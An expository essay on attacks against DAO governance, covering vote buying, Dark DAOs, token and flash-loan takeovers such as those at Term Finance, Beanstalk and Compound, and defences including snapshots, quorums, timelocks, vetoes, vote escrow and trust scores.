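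Reducing the prize for fraud can be easier than raising the price of an account. In the earlier example of quadratic funding, a cheat used 1,000 accounts to take almost half of a $100,000 pool. At $30 per account, he would spend $30,000 and make a profit of nearly $20,000. If no project could receive more than 10 percent of the pool, he would need 334 accounts, costing $10,020, to collect the maximum of $10,000. But if he could use the same accounts in four rounds, each would cost him only $7.50 per round, and the fraud would be profitable again. The prize in the test therefore has to include everything an attacker could win before the credentials expire or the organisers cancel them.

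Bennett and colleagues also suggest an identity quorum, under which a proposal needs the support of a minimum number of verified people as well as enough token votes. They combine it with a rule that discounts large balances, but a group could instead use it with one vote per token. At $30 per identity, a quorum of 500 people would then add about $15,000 to the cost of an attack. That is little protection by itself, but the attacker would still have to pay full price for the tokens.

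## Preventing the sale of votes

An attacker doesn't have to pay the full price of a token if its owner will sell only the vote. Owners often have reason to sell their votes cheaply, and an identity check doesn't stop them.

### A bribe of five points

In *Votes as buy orders*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, Buterin imagines a decision in which an attacker would gain 20,000 points and each of 1,000 voters would lose 100. Each voter has a 1 percent chance of deciding the result, so voting for the attacker loses that voter 1 point on average. If the attacker pays 5 points for the vote, the voter comes out 4 points ahead, but the other 999 voters lose a total of 999 points on average. If everyone accepts, the attacker spends 5,000 points to gain 20,000, and the voters lose 100,000 in total and get 5,000 back.

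Each voter ends up 95 points worse off, yet nobody would gain by refusing alone. Whether the other 999 all accept or all refuse, one voter's choice doesn't change the outcome, and accepting earns that voter 5 points. A voter who is sure their vote won't be decisive would sell it for even less.

The attacker saves money by bribing more people than he needs. If he paid only 501 of the 1,000 and the rest opposed him, each of the 501 could defeat the measure by refusing. Each would want more than 100 points, or over 50,000 in total. *Buying voters* (2024) analyzes a similar case with three committee members, each of whom would lose a privately known amount between 0 and 1. A bribe slightly above 8/27 (about 0.3) to each member leaves only one equilibrium, in which all three accept, although they lose 0.5 each on average.

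Some commenters on Buterin's post doubted that real voters would behave this way. One expected many to refuse out of conformity or fear of punishment, but thought the same people would still accept a disguised bribe, such as a good interest rate on their tokens.

### Bribes that cost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) describes an even cheaper way to buy votes. Suppose three neighbours own a green space, and a developer wants to buy it for very little and build on it. The sale needs two of their three votes, and each neighbour would lose 100 from it. The developer promises to pay each neighbour 101 if they vote yes and exactly one other neighbour does too, and nothing otherwise. The table shows one neighbour's gain or loss.

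| Votes of the other two | Vote no | Vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 0 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | +1 |
| Both yes | −100 | −100 |

Voting yes is never worse than voting no, and in one case it is better. If all three neighbours therefore vote yes, no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets the land without paying any bribes.

The neighbours could still block the developer by all voting no, since none of them would gain by switching alone. The developer can prevent that by adding a tiny payment for every yes vote. Dal Bó shows that the method works for a committee of any size and any voting rule except unanimity. Under unanimity every yes vote is decisive, so the developer would have to pay all three neighbours. If the neighbours promise each other to vote no, that doesn't help unless something enforces the promise, such as a fine for voting yes.

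The briber needs voters to believe his promise. In Buterin's example, an attacker who offered 101 points for each decisive vote would owe 50,601 points if exactly 501 people voted yes, but he stands to gain only 20,000, so voters might reasonably doubt that he would pay. If he could lock that much money in a smart contract for the length of the vote, they would have no reason to doubt him, and he would expect to get it all back.

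### What blockchains change

*On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs*, a 2018 post by Philip Daian and colleagues, gives three reasons why bribing a national electorate is difficult: vote buying is usually a crime, a secret ballot lets voters take the money and vote the other way, and the buyer may not pay. On a blockchain, anyone can usually see how a wallet voted, and a smart contract can pay the voter automatically on proof of the vote. Wallets without names also give the buyer and the voter some protection from prosecution. Vote buying may not be illegal in a DAO, and *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) notes that the law increasingly permits the buying of shareholder votes.

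Financial markets also let people hold votes without the usual financial risk. In Buterin's example, an attacker buys tokens and also shorts the same number, betting that their price will fall. If a bad decision halves the price, the gain on the bet cancels the loss on the tokens, so the attacker has votes but no financial stake in the result. With a larger bet, the attacker would profit from the damage, a danger that Balietti and colleagues also describe. An exchange can similarly pay interest on customers' deposits and use the deposited tokens to vote for its own benefit, in which case the customers have in effect sold their votes, perhaps without noticing.

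Delegates are another cheap target, since they may own few of the tokens they vote with. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, concludes that bribing them could cost much less than bribing the holders. An attacker also has fewer people to bribe, perhaps only two, since the two largest delegates have at least half of the delegated votes in the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues studied.

### Dark DAOs

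When a smart contract buys votes openly, other members can at least see it happening. Daian and colleagues also described a hidden version, called a Dark DAO, in which software inside secure computer chips runs a pool of vote sellers. Each side can verify through this system that the other will keep the bargain. Sellers keep control of their money and give up only their votes. Outsiders cannot tell how many people have joined, how much money is behind the pool or what would set off an attack. Even the organisers may not know how many members there are.

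Small holders would have the same reason to join a pool as Buterin's voters have to take 5 points. People who never vote would be ideal recruits. Even a rumour of a pool could do damage, since someone who expects to lose a vote could discredit the result by setting up a pool for the other side.

In 2018, running a vote-buying pool on secure hardware faced practical obstacles, including the need for a licence from the chip's manufacturer. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) found that existing hardware was good enough. A DAO cannot rule out such a pool by inspecting its voting records, because the bought votes would look like any others.

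### Votes for sale on Arbitrum

Some vote markets operate openly. In DAOs such as Curve and Balancer, token holders decide which trading pools receive newly issued tokens, and projects that want those tokens pay holders for their votes. Many people in cryptocurrency regard this as normal business. LobbyFi extended vote buying to ordinary proposals and elections. Holders delegate their tokens to LobbyFi, which sells the votes and shares the proceeds with them, so people who would not have voted earn a little money.

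In April 2025 a buyer paid LobbyFi 5 ETH, about $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million ARB, the token that governs Arbitrum. The tokens were worth more than $6.5 million, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. The votes therefore cost about 15 cents per $100 of tokens. The buyer used the votes to support a candidate for a committee that oversees part of the DAO's work. The seat paid 66 ETH over 12 months, according to Digital Money Box's *Lobby Finance Vote-Buying on Arbitrum Raises Alarms Over DAO Security*, so the votes cost less than one month's pay. In another sale, 20.1 million votes sold for 0.0652 ETH, or about $130 at the same exchange rate.

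The candidate, who said he had not asked for the votes, did not win. The bought votes lifted him into the top five of 12 candidates, but there were only three seats. In the forum thread *DAO Discussion*, one group of delegates pointed out that the same purchase could have decided an election for five seats.

Most delegates who replied in the thread nevertheless opposed a ban. They argued that holders may do as they like with their tokens and that a ban would lead them to sell votes in secret. One delegate added that LobbyFi publishes each sale immediately, which had allowed others to respond by voting strategically for rival candidates. Those who disliked the sales worried that positions would lose legitimacy if people could buy them.

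One proposal was to limit how many votes a single voter could give to one candidate. With a limit of 10 million, LobbyFi would have had to spread the rest of its votes over other candidates. But LobbyFi could avoid the limit by collecting delegations in two wallets instead of one.

Vote buying also undermined an existing Arbitrum rule that candidates who voted for themselves should also support enough other candidates to fill all the seats. Entropy's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures* proposed dropping the rule because a candidate could evade it by sending money to a new wallet and buying votes from there, leaving candidates who obeyed the rule at a disadvantage.

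That autumn, Arbitrum held an election for its Security Council, which can veto decisions by the DAO and, if nine of its 12 members agree, make emergency changes to the network's software. A security firm bought LobbyFi's votes for its own candidacy, apparently for 1.4 ETH, and announced the purchase. In blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, the firm called it a stress test and promised to resign if elected. Delegates who had kept votes in reserve used them to push the firm out of the top six, and it was not elected.

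Some delegates thanked blockful for exposing a real weakness at little cost. Entropy accused it of creating the danger it wanted to be paid to study, and said that a win could have damaged confidence in the network. Blockful replied that it had raised the risk months earlier and failed to get funding. It estimated that a guaranteed seat would take about 30 million ARB, worth $8.5 million, much more than LobbyFi controlled in the spring.

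Both elections support the delegates' claim that publicity helps, but people knew about the purchase in both. An attacker could buy votes from a seller who does not publish sales, and delegates would then have no reason to hold votes back. The organisers of the 2026 council election for AGV, Arbitrum's fund for investing in games, proposed a different safeguard. If a candidate won only because of votes bought on a platform, the whole DAO would vote on whether to confirm the result. This safeguard also works only if somebody can identify the purchase, and the same votes could be for sale again in the second vote.

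### Votes without receipts

A buyer who cannot check how someone voted has little reason to pay. Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure, or MACI, is voting software designed to make checking impossible. Buterin set out the idea in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, and it works as follows:

1. Each voter registers a public key and keeps the matching private key, which she uses to sign her votes.
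2. During the vote, she sends encrypted messages to the blockchain. A message can contain a vote or replace her key with a new one.
3. An operator, usually called the coordinator, decrypts the messages in order and ignores any signed with a key that is no longer valid.
4. The coordinator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that it follows from the messages.

Suppose Ann has promised to sell a yes vote. She first sends a message that replaces her key. She then signs a yes vote with the old key and shows it to the buyer. He can confirm that the message is on the blockchain and contains a yes, but he cannot see that the key change made it void. Ann can use her new key to vote no. She can also vote again later, since only her last valid vote counts.

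This protection depends on the coordinator, who can read every vote. A dishonest coordinator could tell buyers, perhaps for a fee, which sellers had kept their promises. The proof prevents the coordinator from changing or leaving out votes, but the coordinator can refuse to finish the count, and nobody else can finish it. ctrlc03, Guilding and NicoSerranoP describe a version for token voting in *MACI Aragon Plugin* and say that the developers plan to divide the coordinator's role among several parties. *Adding anonymization to MACI* proposes a change that would keep votes private even from a dishonest coordinator, who could still help bribers but could not expose everyone's choices.

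Ann could also sell the key itself. Buterin's design discourages this with a deposit that anyone who obtains the key can take. This deterrent is weak if a key is good for only one vote, as it was in most early uses of MACI. The developers therefore redesigned the system to let people use the same key repeatedly. Buterin acknowledged that none of this stops a sale in which the key is held in secure hardware that both sides trust, the technology behind Dark DAOs. If each person has one vote, MACI also needs a separate identity check.

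Token voting gives buyers a simpler way around MACI. A buyer who pays holders to delegate their tokens to him casts the votes himself, so he needs no proof of how they were cast. MACI would make LobbyFi's business harder, because customers would have to trust LobbyFi to vote as promised, but LobbyFi could still hand the delegated votes over to them directly. A DAO that wants MACI's full protection would have to restrict delegation as a vote approaches, and accept a slower count and higher fees on Ethereum's main network.

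### How much secrecy helps

Secret ballots protect voters from threats as well as bribes. ctrlc03 and colleagues point out that large holders can punish small ones for voting the wrong way, for example by excluding them from later partnerships. But many DAOs that advertise private voting publish the ballots afterwards. Snapshot's "shielded voting" hides votes only until the poll closes, so a briber can wait until then to check the votes and pay. In 2024, Manzano Kharman and Smyth compared five voting systems, including MACI, and found that none offered lasting ballot secrecy in the strict sense.

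Hiding votes until an election ends keeps late voters from seeing how many votes they need. Entropy found that about the same number of large voters took part in Arbitrum's shielded elections (44 on average) as in its public ones (41). The share of votes cast in the last 24 hours rose from 42 to 51 percent, though Entropy suspected that a new voting schedule explained part of the increase.

Even complete secrecy would not end bribery, because everyone can see whether a proposal passed. A briber can promise certain people money if it does, and they will then want it to pass even though nobody can see how they vote. Dal Bó shows that a briber who relies on such promises has to compensate a majority in full. In Buterin's example, that means paying slightly more than 100 points to each of 501 voters, or about 50,100 points in total, which is more than the 20,000 the attacker would gain. An attacker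 who stood to gain 60,000 would still make a profit of about 9,900, even though the decision would do 100,000 points of damage. Secrecy therefore raises the cost of buying a harmful decision from almost nothing to about half of the harm.

Delegates are a special case because the people who lend them votes need to know how they vote. Dal Bó finds that public voting makes bribery no cheaper when representatives have a lot to lose from being seen to vote badly, and it lets supporters replace those who take bribes. Secrecy is better when supporters are inattentive or would punish the wrong votes. By that test, a DAO should keep individual holders' ballots secret. It should publish delegates' ballots if enough holders check on their delegates and withdraw their tokens when necessary. Publishing ballots would not restrain LobbyFi, because the people who delegate to it expect it to sell their votes.

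### Making supporters buy out opponents

Buterin's post proposes a remedy that doesn't require secrecy. Anyone who votes for a proposal with some number of tokens must also offer to buy the same number at 80 percent of the current price. If the proposal passes, the offer stays open for a week, and anyone who voted against can accept it.

Suppose tokens in the community of 100 are worth $10 each because the shared fund contains $19,900 for 1,990 tokens. A small holder who takes a bribe to vote yes with 10 tokens must be ready to buy another 10 for $80. If the proposal empties the fund, those tokens will be worthless, so a bribe of a few cents is no longer enough. A voter who refuses the bribe gains the right to sell her own 10 tokens for $80. This gives her a reason to vote no even if she is certain that the proposal will pass, which she did not have in the bribery game.

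The scheme also limits what the large holder can take without bribing anyone. If he used his 1,000 tokens to pay himself the whole fund, the other members could sell him their 990 tokens for $7,920, losing $1,980 instead of $9,900. He would still gain $1,980, and he could gain as much by paying himself only a fifth of the fund. The token price would then fall to $8, so nobody would gain by selling to him at $8. One commenter objected that letting people steal up to 20 percent was far from acceptable. Another suggested setting the buying price above the current one, arguing that a good proposal should make tokens more valuable.

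Either price makes voting expensive. The large holder would have to set aside $8,000 for a week to cast all his votes, and an honest supporter of a useful proposal would have to set aside a proportionate amount. Many small holders don't have the spare money, and turnout is already low. Prices can also fall during the week for reasons unrelated to the proposal, so supporters can lose money on a decision that did no harm.

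Buterin considered making opponents post similar offers, which supporters could accept if the proposal failed. A commenter pointed out that someone could then put forward hopeless proposals every week, vote for them and collect free insurance against a fall in the price from everyone who voted no. If those voters tired of this and stopped voting, one of the hopeless proposals might pass. Buterin suggested charging a fee of 1 percent of the money requested, or requiring less from opponents. The fee would discourage requests for large sums, but not proposals that ask for no money and instead hand over control of the DAO.

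## Preventing a takeover by bought or borrowed tokens

Instead of bribing voters, an attacker can buy or borrow tokens and cast the votes himself. This pays when the votes needed to pass a proposal cost less than the proposal gives him. If he buys n tokens at an average price of P and can later sell them at R, he makes a profit when

n(P − R) + fees < G,

where G is what he gains if the proposal passes. A borrower returns the tokens, so he pays only interest and fees.

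If the tokens cost less than G, the attack is profitable even if they end up worthless. If they cost more, it can still be profitable, because the tokens may keep much of their value. An attacker who spends $2 million on tokens to take $1 million from a treasury makes $600,000 if the token price then falls by 20 percent.

### The attack on Term's vaults

Term Finance, a lending protocol on Ethereum, pools people's deposits in vaults and lends them out. On 23 August 2026 an attacker took about $8.5 million from the vaults, roughly two-thirds of what they held, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026). Term Labs, the company behind the protocol, confirmed a "governance exploit" but gave no figure for the loss.

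Depositors received shares in a vault but could vote only after converting them into a separate voting token, which hardly anyone had done. BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) reports that the attacker got 0.485 shares in the vault that held ether, Ethereum's own currency, for half an ether. Converting them gave him 90.7 percent of the votes, because only 0.535 voting tokens then existed. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M* (2026) puts his spending at about $951, while half an ether was worth about $1,190 on the day of the theft. By either figure, he took more than 7,000 times what he paid.

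*Term Finance* (Sawinyh, 2026), written hours after the theft, notes that the attacker owned only 0.017 percent of the vault's shares. Sawinyh concluded that the attacker had not needed a majority because the vault treated silence as consent. BlockSec later analyzed the code and found that a proposal did need a majority of the votes cast, as well as a minimum turnout. *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (Anmol, 2026) gives that minimum as 5 percent. The software calculated it from the voting tokens in existence, so it came to less than 0.03 of a token.

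The proposal was public for six days. Its description, copied from routine proposals, told depositors to vote yes if they wanted to veto the change. If BlockSec's reading of the code is right, anyone who did so would have voted for the theft. The first of the proposal's 17 instructions removed the seven-day delay that should have followed the vote, and later ones sent the attacker 2,842 ether. Twenty-two minutes later, a second wallet drained money from five more vaults in the same way.

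Term Labs shut down the main vaults and revoked the voting system's power over them. OneKey's *Term Labs Says Affected Vault Fixed-Rate Lending Positions Have Been Restored* (2026) reports that the company later also blamed proposals that cut the delays to zero. By 25 August the company had restored the loans connected to the vaults, but this did not recover the stolen deposits. The attacker sent part of the money through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins came from.

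### Borrowed tokens and customers' tokens

Beanstalk, which issued a coin meant to be worth one dollar, lost about $182 million in April 2022 to an attacker who used a flash loan. A flash loan has to be repaid within the same blockchain transaction, or the software cancels everything the borrower did with it. Lenders therefore risk almost nothing and will lend large sums to strangers. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used it to get more than two-thirds of the votes, passed a proposal he had submitted a day earlier, took the money and repaid the loan. The attack worked because Beanstalk counted votes by current balances instead of an earlier snapshot.

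Exchanges can vote with tokens that belong to their customers. In February 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company behind the main website of the Steem blockchain, along with its large holding of Steem's coins. Steem's elected operators feared that he would vote with those coins, so they froze them. Steem let holders vote with coins as soon as they locked them. On 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex locked customers' coins and used them to help vote the operators out, and the replacements lifted the freeze.

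The exchanges withdrew their votes after an outcry, but unlocking the coins took 13 weeks. Much of the community left for Hive, a copy of the blockchain that left out Steemit's coins. Hive later added a 30-day wait before newly locked coins could be used to vote.

In July 2024, a group with both bought and borrowed tokens wanted Compound, a lending protocol, to put 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, into an investment product that the group ran. Pahari and colleagues found that 29 wallets had bought 563,790 COMP through four exchanges over the previous four months. The attackers also borrowed 118,089 COMP from Compound itself. Members of Compound's forum suspected that the group had only about 325,000 COMP.

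Two earlier proposals had failed, with fewer votes against each time. The third passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, and 82 percent of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes. Compound had no way to extend the vote, and nobody could veto the result. The group cancelled the proposal after negotiations over a product that would pay COMP holders part of the protocol's reserves. Compound then appointed someone with the power to veto proposals.

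The attack could have been profitable even though the group's 682,191 votes were worth more than the 499,000 COMP it wanted, because the buyers kept the tokens they had bought.

### Cheap tokens and full treasuries

A token can lose most of its value while the contracts it controls still hold other people's money. This had happened to Neutron, a blockchain whose developers put it into maintenance mode in June 2026, when an attacker spent $20,200 on its tokens that September. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that this was enough to win control of two applications holding $9.5 million. The attacker took $1.8 million before the network's operators stopped the rest. In March, according to The Block, an attacker had put $1.08 million at risk at Moonwell, a lending protocol, with a proposal backed by tokens that cost only about $1,800.

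An attacker tried to take over YAM Finance at the start of September. According to Whale Alert's *YAM Finance faces governance takeover attempt* (2026), he delegated about 504,000 YAM to himself, enough to reach the quorum alone. His proposal could have given him control of the timelock, putting about $337,000 at risk. Because he needed no other voters to meet the quorum, YAM's safety depended on opponents voting against the proposal. The report was published before the vote was settled and does not specify whether he had bought or borrowed the tokens.

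EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* reports an October attack, based on blockchain researcher Spreek's account. The attacker used four transfers funded through Tornado Cash in a last-minute vote, which suggests the tokens were bought, though this isn't clear from Spreek's reported account. The attacker gained control of the DAO and created 25 million new tokens, and about $1 million of users' collateral was then moved out. Extending the voting period after the late votes would have given other holders time to respond.

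Pahari and colleagues reviewed 28 attacks on DAOs from an earlier survey and classified ten as "token acquisition" attacks, in which the attacker obtained enough tokens to influence the vote. Five of the ten succeeded.

### Earlier snapshots and longer locks

A snapshot taken before a proposal becomes known stops anyone from buying votes in response to it. It also prevents voting with flash loans, because the borrower has to repay the loan before the transaction ends and so never appears in a record of past balances.

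A snapshot does not stop an attacker who buys tokens before making the proposal. Term's software took its snapshot when the proposal was created, about four minutes after the attacker had bought his shares. A rule that counted only tokens held for the previous 30 days would have made him wait. It would have done little against the group at Compound, which had been buying for four months.

An early snapshot also keeps new members from voting, including people who would buy tokens to defend the DAO. Holders who have sold their tokens since the snapshot can still vote, even though they no longer have a stake in the DAO. The software could prevent this by counting the lower of a wallet's balance at the snapshot and its balance when its owner votes.

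Some DAOs publish a proposal first and take the snapshot later, so that holders have time to delegate their tokens. An attacker can use that time to buy more tokens. Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 11 wait between one and seven days before voting starts, and eight have no delay.

Locking makes voters keep their tokens until the consequences of the vote are visible. An attacker whose theft destroys the token's price can't sell before it drops, so R in the formula falls. Locking also rules out flash loans and makes ordinary loans more expensive. But a lock can't cost an attacker more than his tokens are worth. If Term had locked the attacker's half an ether forever, the loss would have been negligible to him.

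Locks also reduce the number of voters. In their study of token ownership, Pahari and colleagues found that 15 DAOs require holders to lock tokens before voting. In 32 of the 36 DAOs that require some form of registration, less than half of the eligible tokens were registered. Term's conversion step had the same effect, leaving only half a token able to vote. A DAO that makes people lock or register tokens should therefore measure its quorum against all tokens, including unregistered ones.

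### Quorums and the case of Abracadabra

If Term had calculated its 5 percent minimum from all the shares in the ether vault, the attacker would have needed about 149 shares, worth roughly $370,000. That would have stopped someone with only $1,000, but a richer attacker could still have gone ahead, since he would have recovered his own deposit and taken everyone else's. Even with a quorum of half of all shares, an attacker who deposited as much as everyone else combined could have nearly doubled his money.

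A higher quorum increases the capital an attacker needs, but not necessarily the amount he loses. It is still useful, because large purchases are easier to notice and they push up the price of a thinly traded token. BlockSec recommends setting the quorum as an absolute minimum instead of a percentage of the voting tokens that exist at the time.

However, an absolute minimum can become impossible to meet. Abracadabra, the DAO behind a coin called Magic Internet Money, had a quorum of 3 billion SPELL tokens, but only about 1 billion existed by October 2026, according to a proposal to close the project. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that a first vote on closure drew just over 100 million votes, and that a second proposal, which set its own quorum at 300 million SPELL (worth $26,000), passed with 396 million.

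The proposal offered holders of the coin four cents on the dollar, and critics had called its first version "treasury looting". Only two wallets voted. One, labelled as the project's treasury, cast 296 million votes. The other belonged to the proposal's author, who cast 100 million, nearly all bought with money that came mostly from the treasury wallet. Without the treasury's votes, the proposal would have failed even under the reduced quorum.

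The old rule would have prevented this vote, but also every other vote, including one to fix the quorum. The people who could change the setting on the voting website were unreachable, so the site still shows the proposal as rejected.

Abracadabra could have avoided the deadlock with a quorum that rose and fell with the number of tokens in circulation, excluding those in the treasury. Any proposal to set the quorum below that level should have to pass under the old quorum, and the change should apply only to later proposals. A DAO can also raise the quorum with the stakes, so that access to the whole treasury requires more votes than a small grant. It then has to classify proposals by what their code can do, since an attacker will describe a malicious proposal as routine.

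### Extending a vote after a late swing

A fixed deadline favours whoever votes last. At Compound, only about 119,000 votes in favour were visible until the final 34 minutes, so opponents had little reason to think their votes were needed. Angle, Origin and Frax add two days of voting if a proposal reaches its quorum late. Lido accepts only "no" votes on the last day. Pahari and colleagues found no other DAOs with such a defence among the 48.

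If votes against count towards the quorum, a hard-fought proposal may reach it early, and a rule that extends the vote only when quorum is reached late would then miss a late change of leader. It is safer to extend the vote whenever the leading side changes near the end, but a well-funded group could hold tokens back to prolong every vote it disliked. If the DAO limits the number of extensions, an attacker can again swing the result in the final minute of the last one. Lido avoids this by favouring the status quo, but opponents can then defeat a good proposal at the last minute, when its supporters can't reply.

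### Timelocks that a proposal cannot switch off

Token of Power had no timelock when an attacker acquired more than half of its 16,384 tokens in June 2026. According to BeInCrypto's *$1.58 Million Vanishes in Minutes*, he created a proposal, voted for it and executed it in a single transaction. The proposal gave him 10 billion new tokens, which he exchanged for 944 ether, about $1.585 million, from a trading pool. Bitcoinist reports that the firm TRM Labs blamed the missing timelock and found that the attacker had brought 662 ether to the operation. If he spent all of it, his profit was 282 ether.

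A delay of a few days would have let the pool's investors withdraw their money. But a delay helps only those who can withdraw in that time, and a treasury cannot. Delays also cause problems in emergencies, because a repair to faulty software has to wait while its code reveals the fault to everyone.

Term had a timelock of just over seven days, but the proposal could reset it and then use the new setting immediately. Sawinyh recommends applying the existing delay to any change in its length, or preventing votes from changing it at all. BlockSec adds that a delay only postpones a theft unless someone can cancel the proposal.

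Someone also has to monitor proposals. Faridi (2026), in *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, reports that Binance's monitoring found a proposal aimed at a DAO's $1.2 million treasury with less than 48 hours left. Binance says it helped stop the proposal. At Term, six days passed without an objection.

### Giving a few people a veto

Vetoes have the best record against bought votes. In all five failed token acquisition attacks that Pahari and colleagues identified, trusted people could cancel the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At Venus, another lending protocol, most of the registered votes favoured a proposal to take over the treasury, but the vetoer cancelled it. Yuan Finance also had a vetoer, who failed to act, and the attack succeeded.

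The same power lets a few people block an honest majority. If token holders can dismiss the vetoers by an ordinary vote, an attacker will dismiss them first. If the vetoers can veto their own dismissal, they can stay forever. A fixed term is a reasonable compromise, because an attacker has to wait for it to end and the holders don't need the vetoers' permission to replace them. Vetoers should have no power to spend money or make proposals, so the worst they can do is prevent change.

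A network without a formal veto may still have people who can override a vote. After the attack on Neutron, the operators of Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, halted it for about 24 hours. They moved 1.73 million of its ATOM coins from the attacker's wallet to one controlled by a group of companies that help run the network. This limited the theft but showed that a small group could stop everyone's transactions and take coins from a wallet.

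### A check for an existing vote

Anyone with access to a DAO's rules and past votes can run this check:

1. Find the number of votes an attacker would need. Use the quorum or the most votes that opponents are likely to cast, whichever is larger.
2. Estimate the cost of buying that many tokens, borrowing them or renting their votes, and take the cheapest.
3. Add up everything a proposal can reach, including users' deposits and the power to create tokens. If this exceeds the cost, the DAO depends on its other defences.
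4. Check whether tokens bought today can vote on a proposal made today, and whether votes in the last hour extend the deadline.
5. Find out whether one proposal can lower the quorum, shorten the timelock or remove the vetoers, and use the new rules at once.
6. Ask who reads the code of each proposal, and who can cancel it.

Uniswap shows why the third step rarely settles the matter. Its treasury held about 371 million UNI in September 2025 and has since given up 100 million, leaving around 270 million before other spending. At $7.63 per UNI, roughly the price in autumn 2026, that is about $2.1 billion. Outvoting the 125 million UNI that passed UNIfication would cost about $950 million at the same price. In practice, buying so many tokens would raise the price, and selling the stolen ones would lower it. But Pahari and colleagues list Uniswap among seven DAOs where newly bought tokens can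 vote, late votes don't extend the deadline and no outside party can veto a proposal. Uniswap's holders would have about eight days, from the submission of the code to the end of voting, to notice the attack and outvote it.

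## Weighting votes by time, reputation or forecasts

Timelocks and vetoes can stop a bad proposal, but whoever has the most tokens still has the most votes. Some groups have tried weighting votes by things that are harder to buy, such as a long commitment or the trust of other members. Others use markets to predict what a proposal would do, or require a second body to approve it. Rich members keep some advantage under nearly all of these designs, though often a smaller one than under plain token voting.

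### Vote escrow

Under vote escrow, people get votes by locking their tokens, and longer locks bring more votes. The exchange Curve introduced the system. A holder who locks a tokens has

w = a × t/t<sub>max</sub>

votes, where t is the time left on the lock and t<sub>max</sub> is the longest lock allowed, which at Curve is four years. A holder's votes dwindle as the lock runs out, unless the holder extends it. Curve's shortest lock is one week. Someone who chooses it needs 208 times as many tokens as someone who locks for four years to get the same number of votes, as Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan (2023), in *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model*, point out.

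Suppose the 99 small holders in the community of 100 lock their coins for four years and the large holder locks his for one. They then have 990 votes to his 250. But he can regain his majority by locking for four years too, and he can probably spare the money more easily than they can.

In March 2023, Curve's holders had locked 46 percent of all tokens, and the locks had an average of three and a half years left. Of the 9,551 wallets with locked tokens, 2,555 had voted on which trading pools should receive newly issued tokens, which earns voters money. An average of 24 wallets voted on each proposal to add a pool to the list of those eligible.

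The long locks did not keep short-term buyers out. Convex, the intermediary that locks tokens for other people, had 45 percent of the locked tokens, and its voters had to lock Convex's token for only 16 weeks. Projects could also pay those voters through a market called Votium, which required no lock and had distributed $248 million. After the first eight rounds, the correlation between a pool's share of the payments and its share of the votes was 0.99. The correlation doesn't prove that the payments caused the votes. For example, Frax, which issues a coin meant to be worth one dollar, paid others to support its pools and also voted for them.

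Lloyd and colleagues estimate that a vote cost Frax 5.1 cents if it locked Curve's tokens, 2.2 cents through Convex and 1.5 cents through Votium. The comparison overstates the cost of locking, because it counts the full price of tokens that Frax will get back. Even so, a buyer could get four-year votes for a fortnight without locking any tokens for four years.

### Conviction voting

Conviction voting rewards people for leaving their tokens on the same proposal. If x is the number of tokens now supporting a proposal, its support in period t is

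y(t) = a·y(t − 1) + x,

where a is the fraction of the previous period's support that carries over. With a = 0.9, 100 tokens give 100 units of support in the first period, 190 in the second and 271 in the third. Support stops growing when y = 0.9y + 100, so it approaches 1,000. It is about half way there, at 522, after seven periods. The proposal passes if its support reaches a threshold.

This rule would have made the late swing at Compound much harder, because tokens that arrive in the last period count for a tenth of the weight they would eventually reach. *Hybrid-DAOs* (2024) describes a version in which holders lose all their accumulated support when they switch to another proposal. It warns that people may then stick with a choice they no longer believe in.

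Waiting can't make up for having too few coins. If the threshold is 5,000, supporters with 500 coins between them approach it but never reach it, however long they wait. The large holder in the community of 100 would pass that threshold alone in the seventh period. The formula also doesn't count votes against a proposal, so the other 99 members couldn't stop him from paying himself unless the group added a way to object. Conviction voting suits a steady stream of small grants better than decisions that some members urgently need to block.

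Vote escrow and conviction voting both weight votes in proportion to the number of tokens, so splitting tokens among wallets gives a voter no advantage. For the same reason, someone who commits 100 times as many tokens for the same time still has 100 times the weight.

### Trust scores at Stacker News

Reputation can break the link with wealth, if the software has a way to decide whose opinion to trust. Stacker News calculates its users' trust scores with a method called TrustRank. It adapts PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. Each user has one unit of trust to divide among the others, and a few "seed" users start with trust of their own. If m<sub>ij</sub> is the fraction of user i's trust that goes to user j, then j's score is

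v<sub>j</sub> = s × seed<sub>j</sub> + (1 − s) × (m<sub>1j</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + m<sub>2j</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + …),

where s sets how strongly the seeds influence the result and the seed values add up to 1.

Suppose Ann is the only seed and divides her trust equally between Bob and Carol. Bob divides his equally between Ann and Carol, and Carol trusts only Bob. If s is 0.5, Ann scores 0.56, Bob 0.24 and Carol 0.20. A thousand fake accounts that trust only one another score nothing, because no trust reaches them from Ann. If they fool Carol into giving them half of her trust, they score 0.09 in total, however many there are. TrustRank can therefore resist splitting without checking anyone's identity.

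On Stacker News, Ann's trust in Bob would depend mainly on how often she agreed with him about posts that he had tipped first. The software uses a cautious estimate, so two agreements out of two count for much less than 200 out of 200. According to SimpleStacker, the trust calculation in each section of the forum starts from the section's founder, along with two users whom the site trusts from the start if the section is less active. Members can therefore gain influence by quickly tipping posts that the founder will like. This reduces the power of rich users but gives more weight to the founder's taste.

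The scores are also easy to game. In *Feedback on trust graph calculations*, ed-kung explains that the software dates a user's support from the first tip, however small. A user can tip one satoshi on many new posts, wait to see which become popular and then add larger tips to those. The software treats the user as an early judge of quality, even though the larger tips came after the posts were already popular. Giving each payment its own date would remove most of the advantage.

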